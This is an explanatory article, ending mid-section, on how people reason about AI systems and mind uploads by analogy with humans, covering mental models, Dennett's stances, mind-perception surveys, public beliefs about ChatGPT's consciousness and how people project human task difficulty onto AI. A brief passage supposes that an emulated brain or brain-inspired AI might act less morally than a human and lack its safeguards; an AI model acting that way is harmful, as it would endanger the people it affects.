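# How people reason about artificial minds and uploaded humans by analogy with human minds

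## What it means to reason about a machine as if it were a person

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human. People have long done this with animals and the weather, and they now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). They thank a voice assistant, or get annoyed when it misunderstands a request. They also use what they know about other people to guess what an AI system can do, what it will do, and whether it might turn against them.

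Much of this reasoning now concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude. People reason similarly when they speculate about mind uploads. A mind upload, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer.

How people reason about such systems is a separate question from whether the systems behave as that reasoning predicts. A psychologist can make a good deal of progress on the first question by observing what people infer, without knowing how the machine works, but answering the second requires evidence about the machine.

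### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, which they use to predict what it will do. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, gives the example of home thermostats. Willett Kempton interviewed householders and found two models of the thermostat among them. In the valve model, the dial controls how hard the furnace works, so turning it far up warms the house faster. In the threshold model, which is correct for most household systems, the dial sets a target temperature and the furnace runs at a constant rate. Kempton then checked thermostat records from real homes. Some families changed the setting twice a day, which fits the threshold model. Others kept pushing it up and down over a wide range, which wastes a lot of fuel but makes sense if the dial is a valve.

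The valve model seems to have come from an analogy, since the people who held it compared the furnace to a tap or a gas pedal. Such analogies are common, and they can help as well as mislead. Gentner and Gentner (1982), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied people who pictured electric current either as water in a pipe or as a crowd moving through a hall. Batteries are easy to picture as pumps in the water analogy, but resistors are awkward, while the crowd analogy handles resistors well, as gates between halls, but has no good place for batteries. People with the water picture made better predictions about combinations of batteries, and people with the crowd picture did better on resistors. An analogy can therefore work well for one kind of prediction and poorly for another, and the same could easily be true of picturing an AI as a sort of person.

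People can also hold inconsistent mental models of the same domain without noticing. Gentner reports that some novices explained a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle evaporating another way. Someone might likewise think of a chatbot as a colleague when asking it for advice and as a search engine when it gets a date wrong.

People compare chatbots to people partly because chatbots talk. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work a "theory of machine", and describes treating an AI like a person as a coping strategy. The system is opaque, often even to the engineers who built it, and other humans are the most familiar frame of reference people have.

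### Two accounts of how people read minds

That frame of reference includes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and feelings. For example, if we know that Steve wants a banana and believes that the shop has some and his kitchen has none, we can explain why he has just left the house and guess where he is going. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), which sets out two rival accounts of how this ability works.

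According to the theory-theory, people apply a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about behaviour. One of its laws might be that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Some defenders think children work out such laws from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think a large part of the knowledge is innate. According to the simulation theory, people need few laws because they can imagine being in the other person's place. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having her goals and beliefs, uses his own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that choice to her. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two methods to predicting how an airplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, as in the theory-theory, or build and test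 a model airplane, as in simulation, where one's own mind serves as the model.

Simulation typically goes wrong when people attribute their own state of mind to the person they are simulating. They do this by default, and correcting for differences takes effort because they have to set aside their own knowledge and preferences. People often fail to do this fully, for instance by assuming that others know what they know.

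A dispute between the two camps bears directly on machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that another person is relevantly similar to the simulator, who can use his own decision-making machinery to simulate that person but has no such machinery in common with a bridge.

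An AI system has to fall somewhere between a neighbour, whose behaviour we can predict by imagining ourselves in their place, and a bridge, whose behaviour we can predict only with a theory of how it works. People can imagine themselves as a chatbot as easily as they can imagine themselves as a neighbour, but that ease is no evidence that they and the chatbot share a process. Heal thinks simulation works for rational steps from one thought to another, such as from wanting sushi to phoning the sushi restaurant. She thinks it does not work for a drug's effects on someone's mind, because predicting those requires information about the drug. By the same reasoning, a person might follow an LLM's argument from premises to conclusion quite well and still have no idea how another month of training would change the model. For human minds, many theorists now accept some mixture of simulation and theory.

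### Dennett's three stances

Dennett had earlier offered an account of prediction that does not depend on likeness to humans. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, or stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its moves.

Someone taking the physical stance would predict the machine's move by tracing its electrical state through the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody would do it. People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

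From the design stance, she would ignore the wiring and read the program. If the code searches a fixed number of moves ahead and adds up the value of the pieces, she can carry out the same steps and arrive at the same move, as long as the machine is working as designed.

A person who takes the intentional stance toward a chess program treats it as having beliefs and desires and as acting rationally on them. She assumes that it wants checkmate, would rather not lose its queen, and knows where every piece is. So she predicts that it will probably move the queen to safety unless it has a better move. This prediction takes seconds. It fails if the program has a flaw that no rational player would have, or if she cannot work out the best move.

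Dennett argued that the intentional stance is sometimes the only practical one. Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the design stance can never work for neural networks, the large webs of adjustable numerical connections on which LLMs run. A full theory of such a network would be a list of billions of connection strengths, and the only way to make a prediction from the list would be to run the network. That seems right about complete theories but too strong about partial ones. Knowing only that developers trained a system to predict human text, or to win at chess, is rough design knowledge, and it already supports some expectations and rules out others.

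Dennett treated the intentional stance as a practical choice and did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. The same person can play the machine from one stance and repair it from another. The stance also borrows very little from human psychology. Dennett imagined explorers on a distant planet who predict its inhabitants' behaviour by working out what it would be sensible for them to do, given their needs and senses. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the explorers carry over only rationality, perception and action, and need not suppose that the creatures share any human pleasures or weaknesses.

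Everyday anthropomorphism usually attributes more than goals to a machine. Someone who expects a chess program to protect its queen is relying on its goal of winning. Someone who expects it to play recklessly after a humiliating loss is also assuming that it has pride, which doesn't follow from that goal. Here, projection means attributing a feature known from humans to an AI or an upload without separate evidence for it. The AI or upload may still have that feature, but we need to ask what would count as a reason to expect it.

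### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Reasoning from people to machines is a form of argument by analogy, and philosophers have studied how such arguments succeed and fail. They have four parts: a known case, a new case, the features the two share, and another feature of the known case that the arguer infers the new one also has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life. Earth is the known case, and the new case could be Mars. Both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, so Mars might also have living things, as Earth does.

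Counting similarities for an argument by analogy and differences against it is not enough to measure its strength. John Stuart Mill held something close to the view that every similarity adds support, as long as nobody knew it to be irrelevant. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Yet nobody would conclude that congruent line segments tend to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

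In the philosopher Mary Hesse's view, the known case must instead contain a causal relation between the shared features and the inferred one, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the new case. Reid's argument seems weak by this standard, unless having a moon or turning on an axis helps cause life.

Hesse's requirement of a causal connection is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He guessed that lightning would also be attracted to metal points, and said that someone should do the experiment. His guess was sensible even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this thirteenth one. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, therefore allows statistical,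 functional and other connections as well as causal ones. He still requires that the arguer be able to state the connection clearly in the known case, and that no known difference between the two cases remove something the connection depends on.

An inference from people to artificial minds is as strong as the reasons to think that the features they share cause the inferred feature in people and could also cause it in the machine. When nobody knows the causes, a strong correlation between the shared features and the inferred one can still support the inference, though less strongly.

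A chatbot that apologises for a mistake may not be sorry, even though people who apologise often are. The feature it shares with them, the apology, is at best an effect of remorse, not a cause. An LLM can also produce the same words because the text it learned from is full of apologies. Gentner describes operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant making a similar error when they reasoned from an effect to its cause. They took high pressure as a sign of too much coolant and pumped coolant out, but so little was left that it was turning to steam, which had raised the pressure.

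The same difficulty arises even for other humans. Mill argued that other people have minds because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings. Critics replied that he was generalising from a single case, his own. Of the defences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Alec Hyslop's bears most on machines. Hyslop concedes that similar behaviour does not prove similar causes, but argues that similar causes can be expected to have similar effects. Other people have brains and bodies like one's own, so their physical states should give rise to similar mental states. Whether this argument extends to an artificial mind depends on which causes that mind shares with people.

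### Three kinds of artificial mind

An agent that learned a game purely from reward may share very little with people. Leela, a chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions Leela's reputation for an "alien" style and links it to the lack of human data. Other commentators have called the same family of programs more human in style than older engines, so impressions of style are weak evidence of how much a program shares with people.

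In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how closely chess engines play like people. They took positions from online games between people, grouped by the players' skill rating, and checked how often an engine picked the move the human had played. Stockfish, a conventional engine, did badly, and weakening it did not make its play more human. Its strongest version predicted moves better than the weakened versions did for players at almost every level, including weak players. Another engine, Leela, matched more human moves than the weakened versions of Stockfish did, but its accuracy hardly varied with the players' skill.

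The researchers then adapted Leela's type of network, trained it on human games, and called the result Maia. It predicted human moves much better than either engine. For players rated around 1100, well below the site's average, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Maia matched their moves over 50 percent of the time, and Stockfish about 35 percent.

Maia also differed from Leela in other ways, such as choosing moves without searching ahead, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of human data. Comparing the Maias with one another comes closer. The team trained nine versions, each on games from a different band of skill, and each version predicted moves best near the band it had learned from. A network seems to have played like a particular sort of person because it learned from that sort of person. Leela's partial success is about as much as the intentional stance would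 lead one to expect, since Leela shares the rules and the goal with human players, and good moves are often good for anyone.

An LLM is more like Maia than Leela. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is causally connected to people through what they wrote. It has had no childhood, body or hormones. It may plausibly share human patterns that show up in text, but it is much less likely to share patterns that depend on the rest of human biology.

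An upload would share the internal machinery of a human mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is an LLM trained on someone's diary. It could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. Human emulation is not close. According to the report, no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

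Human psychology should predict an upload's behaviour better than that of the other two, whether or not the upload is the same person as the original. An upload would reproduce the causes of human behaviour that lie inside the brain, though perhaps not those outside it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulated brain would have a different environment and different abilities from the original, and so might not behave as morally as the person did. It raises a stronger concern about AI designs that only take inspiration from the brain. Researchers could use what they know about human drives to anticipate dangers in such a system, but it might lack the safeguards that come with an exact copy.

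## When people see a mind in a machine, and what kind of mind

People need very little prompting to see a mind in something. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). The shapes had no faces and did not speak, so viewers could base their descriptions only on how the shapes moved.

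A viewer might see a cue, such as one shape staying close behind another. If she thinks the rear shape is chasing the one in front, she attributes a goal to it. If she also thinks the one in front is frightened, she attributes a feeling too. People may take all these steps in a moment and without noticing, but they can also take some without the others, and with machines they often do.

The psychologist Justin Barrett has an evolutionary explanation for why the threshold is so low. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but missing a real predator can be fatal, so a tendency to detect too many agents would have helped our ancestors survive. This plausibly explains false alarms in general, but not why people see more of a mind in one machine than in another.

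### From moving shapes to programs that talk

Language is a much stronger cue than movement. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a chatbot called ELIZA. It picked out keywords in what a user typed and used simple rules to turn them into a reply, often a question. Users still credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to see more understanding, empathy or intelligence in a program than its workings justify.

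The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly when people keep talking to ELIZA, but survives long conversations with an LLM. Freire and colleagues are not convinced that this makes the impression more accurate, since a better performance could simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. They call the general phenomenon "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People are understandably prone to it, because until recently only a person could use words appropriately in all sorts of circumstances, which Descartes thought was the only reliable outward sign of thought.

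*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which an LLM seemed more conscious when it expressed emotion or reflected on its own thinking than when it displayed knowledge. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists examples of such cues, including phrases like "I might be wrong" and references to a personal past. The survey also found that the same cue could make an LLM seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. Perhaps some readers take "I feel sad" as a report and others take it as a sign of imitation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) ranks distinctive voices and photorealistic avatars above plain text as cues that lead people to see an AI as a person.

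People may also respond socially to a machine without attributing a mind to it. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers as social actors. In one supporting experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that same computer asked for their opinion than when a different computer did, much as people soften criticism when they give it in person. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that this view does not require people to consciously believe that the computer has human characteristics. They may just be applying etiquette, stereotypes and other social habits that the situation triggers.

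### Three factors that make attribution more likely

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that how much people anthropomorphise depends on three factors.

One factor in whether people anthropomorphise something is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, compared with knowledge about the thing itself. So we would expect people to anthropomorphise more when something looks or behaves like a human, and less when they have another good explanation for what it does.

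People also need to predict and control what is around them, and thinking of a machine as humanlike gives them some basis for predicting it. The theory therefore implies that a machine will seem to have more of a mind when it behaves unpredictably and the user depends on it. For example, a laptop that often crashes when its user has a deadline should seem more wilful than one that works reliably.

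The last factor is the need for company. Lonely people should be quicker to find a companion in a machine than people who have spent the day with friends.

LLMs seem to score high on all three, since they talk like people, surprise their users and are always available. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, uses the theory to explain why most respondents attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. But the survey didn't test this explanation, since the associations it reports are with age, education and politics. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical.

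The evidence on knowledge is mixed. A University of Waterloo release about a US survey reports that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. This would count against the theory if using ChatGPT taught people how it works, but it may not, since someone can talk to a chatbot every day without learning that. The causation could also run the other way, with people who sense a mind in the chatbot coming back more often.

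### Agency and experience

None of this shows what kind of mind people see. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people see minds as differing only in amount or along several dimensions. They chose 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

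Each survey covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or a personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, rating on a five-point scale which of the two was, say, more able to feel pain. The team collected 2,399 completed surveys and averaged the answers to give every character a score on each of 18 capacities.

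The researchers then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. Hunger and fear, for example, are correlated if characters that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. They used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among the capacities, and found two.

One dimension, experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. In this kind of analysis, each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variation. Experience accounted for 15.85 of the 18 units (88 percent) and agency for 1.46 (8 percent).

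Those percentages are very unequal because most of the variation lies along one line, from things with hardly any mind to adult humans. This may be why people talk as if there were only one dimension. The evidence for a separate dimension of agency probably comes largely from unusual characters, such as God, who scored high on agency and low on experience, and the robot, which scored very low on experience and middling on agency. The dimensions were also linked to different moral judgements. Respondents thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for wrongdoing, and found it more painful to imagine harming those with more experience.

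### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that this method shows how people compare characters, not how they think mental life is organised. Each respondent in the earlier study had considered only one capacity. If one group ranks the characters by joy and another group ranks them similarly by pain, that doesn't show that anyone thinks joy and pain belong together.

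So they reversed the design. In their first study, each of 405 participants judged one entity, either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. They chose these two because people disagree about their capacities. Everyone grants an adult human nearly every capacity, so researchers can learn little from those judgments about which capacities people group together. But if the people who think a robot can feel pride also tend to think it can feel guilt, they presumably see a link between the two.

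The analysis gave three groups of capacities:

- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and other physical sensations.
- **Heart:** embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint.
- **Mind:** seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating, making choices and working toward a goal.

The same grouping appeared in a repeat of the study, in a version where people judged the beetle and the robot side by side, and in one with 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human. When Weisman and colleagues used the original method of comparing characters, they again found experience and agency. Both results therefore seem sound as answers to different questions.

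The newer scheme is more informative about robots. Participants were quite willing to say that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are kinds of experience in a broad sense, but they rejected several abilities that sound like agency, including free will and telling right from wrong. Describing robots as low in experience and middling in agency hides both facts. It is more accurate to say that people attribute mind to robots, but little heart and almost no body.

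The distinction between bodily sensation and thinking may be the most robust part of these models. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* points to evidence that people in diverse cultures make this distinction. Culture still seems to affect what people attribute. In work that Freire and colleagues review, East Asian participants who believed more strongly that things have spirits were more willing to attribute thought to robots but no more willing to attribute emotion, and the reverse was true for Western participants.

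Some answers also depend on what people take the words to mean. Answers about "holding beliefs" grouped with those about pride and guilt, and answers about "having free will" with those about hunger and pain. Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took beliefs to mean convictions and free will to mean being able to move on one's own. So someone who says a chatbot has no beliefs may mean only that it has no convictions.

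### What people attribute to ChatGPT

In the best-known survey about LLMs, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 US residents read a short description of ChatGPT and rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that 67 percent saw some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious and 33 percent saw none.

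The headline overstates the result. The 67 percent includes everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale where 1 means that ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences, so a person who chose 3 counts the same as a person who chose 90.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) show how much difference this makes in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, and this time 57 percent gave a rating above 1. The median rating was 6, and the mean was about 22 because a minority gave much higher ratings. So most people allowed some possibility of consciousness, but usually only a small one. In the Polish survey, which also used a scale from 1 to 100, 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

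The 2024 participants also rated 20 more specific mental states. States related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt, averaged 12. This pattern is similar to the robot Kismet's, but with considerably higher ratings for intelligence.

Between the two US surveys, about a year apart, the share of people who ruled out consciousness in ChatGPT entirely rose from 33 to 43 percent. Participants in the later survey also did a task in which they took advice from ChatGPT, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the task is unlikely to explain the increase, because people who did it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher consciousness ratings than those who did it afterwards.

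Other surveys used different questions, and their figures look inconsistent at first. Anthis and colleagues found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead asked 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to give probabilities. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

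In May 2024, the median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5 percent, and the median AI researcher put it at 1 percent. The means were 16 and 12 percent, because a minority in each group gave much higher estimates. The median estimates for 2034 were 30 percent among the public and 25 percent among researchers, and for 2100 they were 60 and 70 percent. Researchers were also less inclined than the public to think that no AI system would ever have subjective experience.

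These results are fairly consistent. A typical respondent thinks current AI probably has no experiences but doesn't rule it out, and perhaps a fifth think some system already does. AI has changed a great deal since these surveys, so answers about current systems could well be different now.

### How descriptions change the attribution

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mental capacities people attribute to LLMs depend on what they hear about them beforehand, and not only on what the LLMs do. The 470 participants were US adults with no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. They watched one of three videos or none. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator and the same basic explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in whether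 they presented LLMs as machines with certain inner workings, as tools for certain tasks, or as possible companions with intentions of their own.

The team modelled the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The match is a bit loose, because explaining how an LLM produces text is closer to reading a chess program than to tracing the current through the computer's circuits.

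Everyone then rated LLMs from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological groups, which roughly resemble mind, heart and body.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not change physiological ratings. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people were not just repeating what they had heard and seem to have inferred further abilities from the idea of a companion. Even so, the average emotional rating stayed near the bottom of the scale.

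The video that presented LLMs as machines did not lower these ratings compared with watching no video. For the three-factor theory, this suggests that a few minutes of mechanical explanation is not enough to displace a human model. Alternatively, the emotional ratings may already have been too low to fall much, but that can't explain the cognitive ratings.

Nine months later, in August 2025, the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Overall, cognitive ratings had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, while emotional ratings had barely changed. The researchers suggest that the drop came from people's growing familiarity with the technology, although they also screened the two samples a little differently.

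In this follow-up, participants also answered factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictitious LLM. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and half self-contradictory. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who rated LLMs after this task gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before it. So seeing a machine make mistakes can partly reverse the effect of a description. The videos had little effect on how often people relied on Theta's answers.

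How a chatbot is described to people can also change their conversation with it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports on a study in which 310 people talked for about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

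Eighty-eight percent of the people who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79 percent of those given a neutral description and only 44 percent of those told it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, thinks that the negative description made people more suspicious in general and left them to form their own opinion. The descriptions had larger effects on people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot, so the machine's abilities also mattered.

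People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in response. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative, and both trends grew as the conversation went on. A user's beliefs don't change how a thermostat works, but expecting a chatbot to be friendly can partly make it so, and the user may then take its friendliness as evidence that they were right.

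### The separate model people have of machines

People have distinct ideas about how machines work, and don't simply treat them as inferior humans. Levin, Saylor and colleagues tried to identify these ideas in two small experiments that predate LLMs, reported in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*.

In the first, 23 students read about an invented property of a person or a computer and judged what else would have it. Some properties concerned basic information processing, such as grouping memories by when they were formed. Others involved understanding people, such as predicting what someone will do from their preferences. When the properties were described in a person, the students extended 64 percent of the processing ones to a computer, but only 39 percent of the ones about understanding people.

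In the second experiment, each of 33 people read about a man called John, a computer vision system attached to a lifting device, or a robot with a head, arms and legs, and predicted what he or it would do. In one scenario, John or the machine had to sort six objects, either by meaning, with candy in one group and office supplies in the other, or by appearance, with the dark square objects together. In another, John or the machine reached for one of two objects, which then swapped places. People predicted whether the next reach would be for the same object or to the same location.

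Over six such scenarios, participants chose the answer that fits a mind with goals and categories 59 percent of the time for John and 38 percent for the computer. They expected the computer to go more by location and surface features. The robot averaged 45 percent, but participants expected it to be even more mechanical than the computer in some scenarios and more purposeful than John in others. Levin and colleagues suggest that participants had no settled model of robots and worked out an answer each time.

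Wording may explain part of the difference between the results for John and the computer, because the researchers described John and the robot in the language of intentions and the computer in more mechanical terms. Each group also had only ten to twelve people. The result still shows that adults can reason about a computer without basing all their expectations on people. Those expectations may have changed since then, because LLMs can now easily sort candy from staplers by meaning.

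### Whether people believe what they say

Someone might thank a chatbot, say that it "wants" to help and hesitate to close its window. Researchers disagree about how much of this behavior reflects a belief that the chatbot has a mind.

According to the view that grew out of Reeves and Nass's work, people can treat a machine socially without believing it has a mind. Levin and colleagues similarly suggest that adults may distinguish minds from mechanisms when they think about them, but fail to apply the distinction when they behave socially out of habit. The low ratings for consciousness and emotion fit this well. Higher ratings for cognitive abilities are harder to interpret, because someone who rates ChatGPT highly for "remembering things" or "doing computations" may simply be describing what a computer does, without anthropomorphising it.

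Some people clearly do believe it, however. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, the company's LLM, was conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that he sought legal representation for it and that Google ended his employment. Seeking a lawyer for LaMDA suggests that he meant the claim literally. He also worked in the industry, so technical knowledge doesn't always prevent people from forming this belief.

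Freire and colleagues think that knowing an LLM is a computer system may not stop people from responding to it as though it had a human-like mind. The response could work like a visual illusion, in which someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. A user could then have a vivid impression of a mind while sincerely denying that there is one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that separately measured how conscious an AI seemed to participants while they were using it and whether they thought AI systems really are conscious, have feelings and experience pleasure and pain. A single session with an AI that sought a relationship with the user made no reliable difference to what participants thought AI systems really are. After a month of repeated use, belief that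 AI really is conscious was about 5 percentage points higher among people assigned to such an AI, though most participants still did not believe it. The impression that an AI is conscious therefore does not always stay separate from the belief that it is, and a survey of people who have only tried a chatbot a few times may miss the change.

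## Predicting what an AI can do from what people find hard

Someone who thinks an LLM can reason and plan still has to decide whether to trust it with a tax return or a crossword. We make such decisions about other people partly by knowing which tasks are harder. A colleague who can do calculus can surely add up a column of figures, and one who can't add probably can't do calculus.

How hard a task is for people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI systems. Early versions of ChatGPT could pass the exam for an MBA course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Long before LLMs, researchers noticed that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy and do well at ones people find hard, a pattern they call Moravec's paradox.

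In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) asked whether people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They call this expectation "human projection".

### One ability and one scale of difficulty

The account starts with how people judge each other. Suppose an observer wants to predict how well someone will do on a large set of maths problems. Estimating the chance of success on each problem separately would take far too much evidence, so the observer assumes that the person has a single level of ability that can't be observed directly, and that the problems run from easy to hard. The chance of success on every problem rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

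Designers of standardised tests make much the same assumptions, in what they call item response theory. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The chance of success is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher.

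Dreyfuss and Raux also need a condition on how informative each result is. Write p(θ, δ) for the chance of success, and take a more able person (θ′) and a less able one (θ), and a harder task (δ′) and an easier one (δ). The condition has two parts:

p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

(1 − p(θ′, δ′)) / (1 − p(θ, δ′)) ≥ (1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ))

The top line compares the two people's chances of success and implies that succeeding on a hard task is better evidence of high ability than succeeding on an easy one. The bottom line compares their chances of failure and implies that failing an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The Rasch formula satisfies both.

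For example, suppose a person with high ability succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 70 percent of hard tasks, while a person with low ability succeeds on 70 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard tasks. The observer thinks the two ability levels are equally likely, so she initially expects success on a hard task with probability (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45.

She then sees the person fail an easy task. People with high ability fail easy tasks 5 percent of the time and people with low ability 30 percent, so the probability that this person has high ability drops from a half to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14 percent. Her estimate of the person's chance of success on a hard task falls to about 0.27. If the person had failed a hard task instead, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.34, because even people with high ability often fail hard tasks.

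| What the observer has seen | Probability of high ability | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.45 |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 0.27 |
| Failure on a hard task | 27% | 0.34 |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 0.49 |
| Success on a hard task | 78% | 0.59 |

This is sensible reasoning if the observer has the right order of difficulty. Projection enters when she applies it to an AI and uses the human order. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she perceives as

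perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 she assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI, and at λ = 0 she does not project at all.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To see whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test for students from fourth grade to high school. They gave the questions to adults online and defined each question's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. In August 2023, they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, each question once.

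ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for people. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for people, so it did worse than they did on the easy ones. How hard people found a question explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

The main experiment asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and asked 222 others to estimate this for a randomly chosen person. Nobody mentioned difficulty to either group. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

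On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80 percent chance of success and a person 64 percent, so they did not think of ChatGPT as an ordinary human. But their estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90 percent on the easiest questions to 65 percent on the hardest. They expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. How hard a question is for humans explained about 12 percent of the variation in estimates for ChatGPT and 39 percent in estimates for people.

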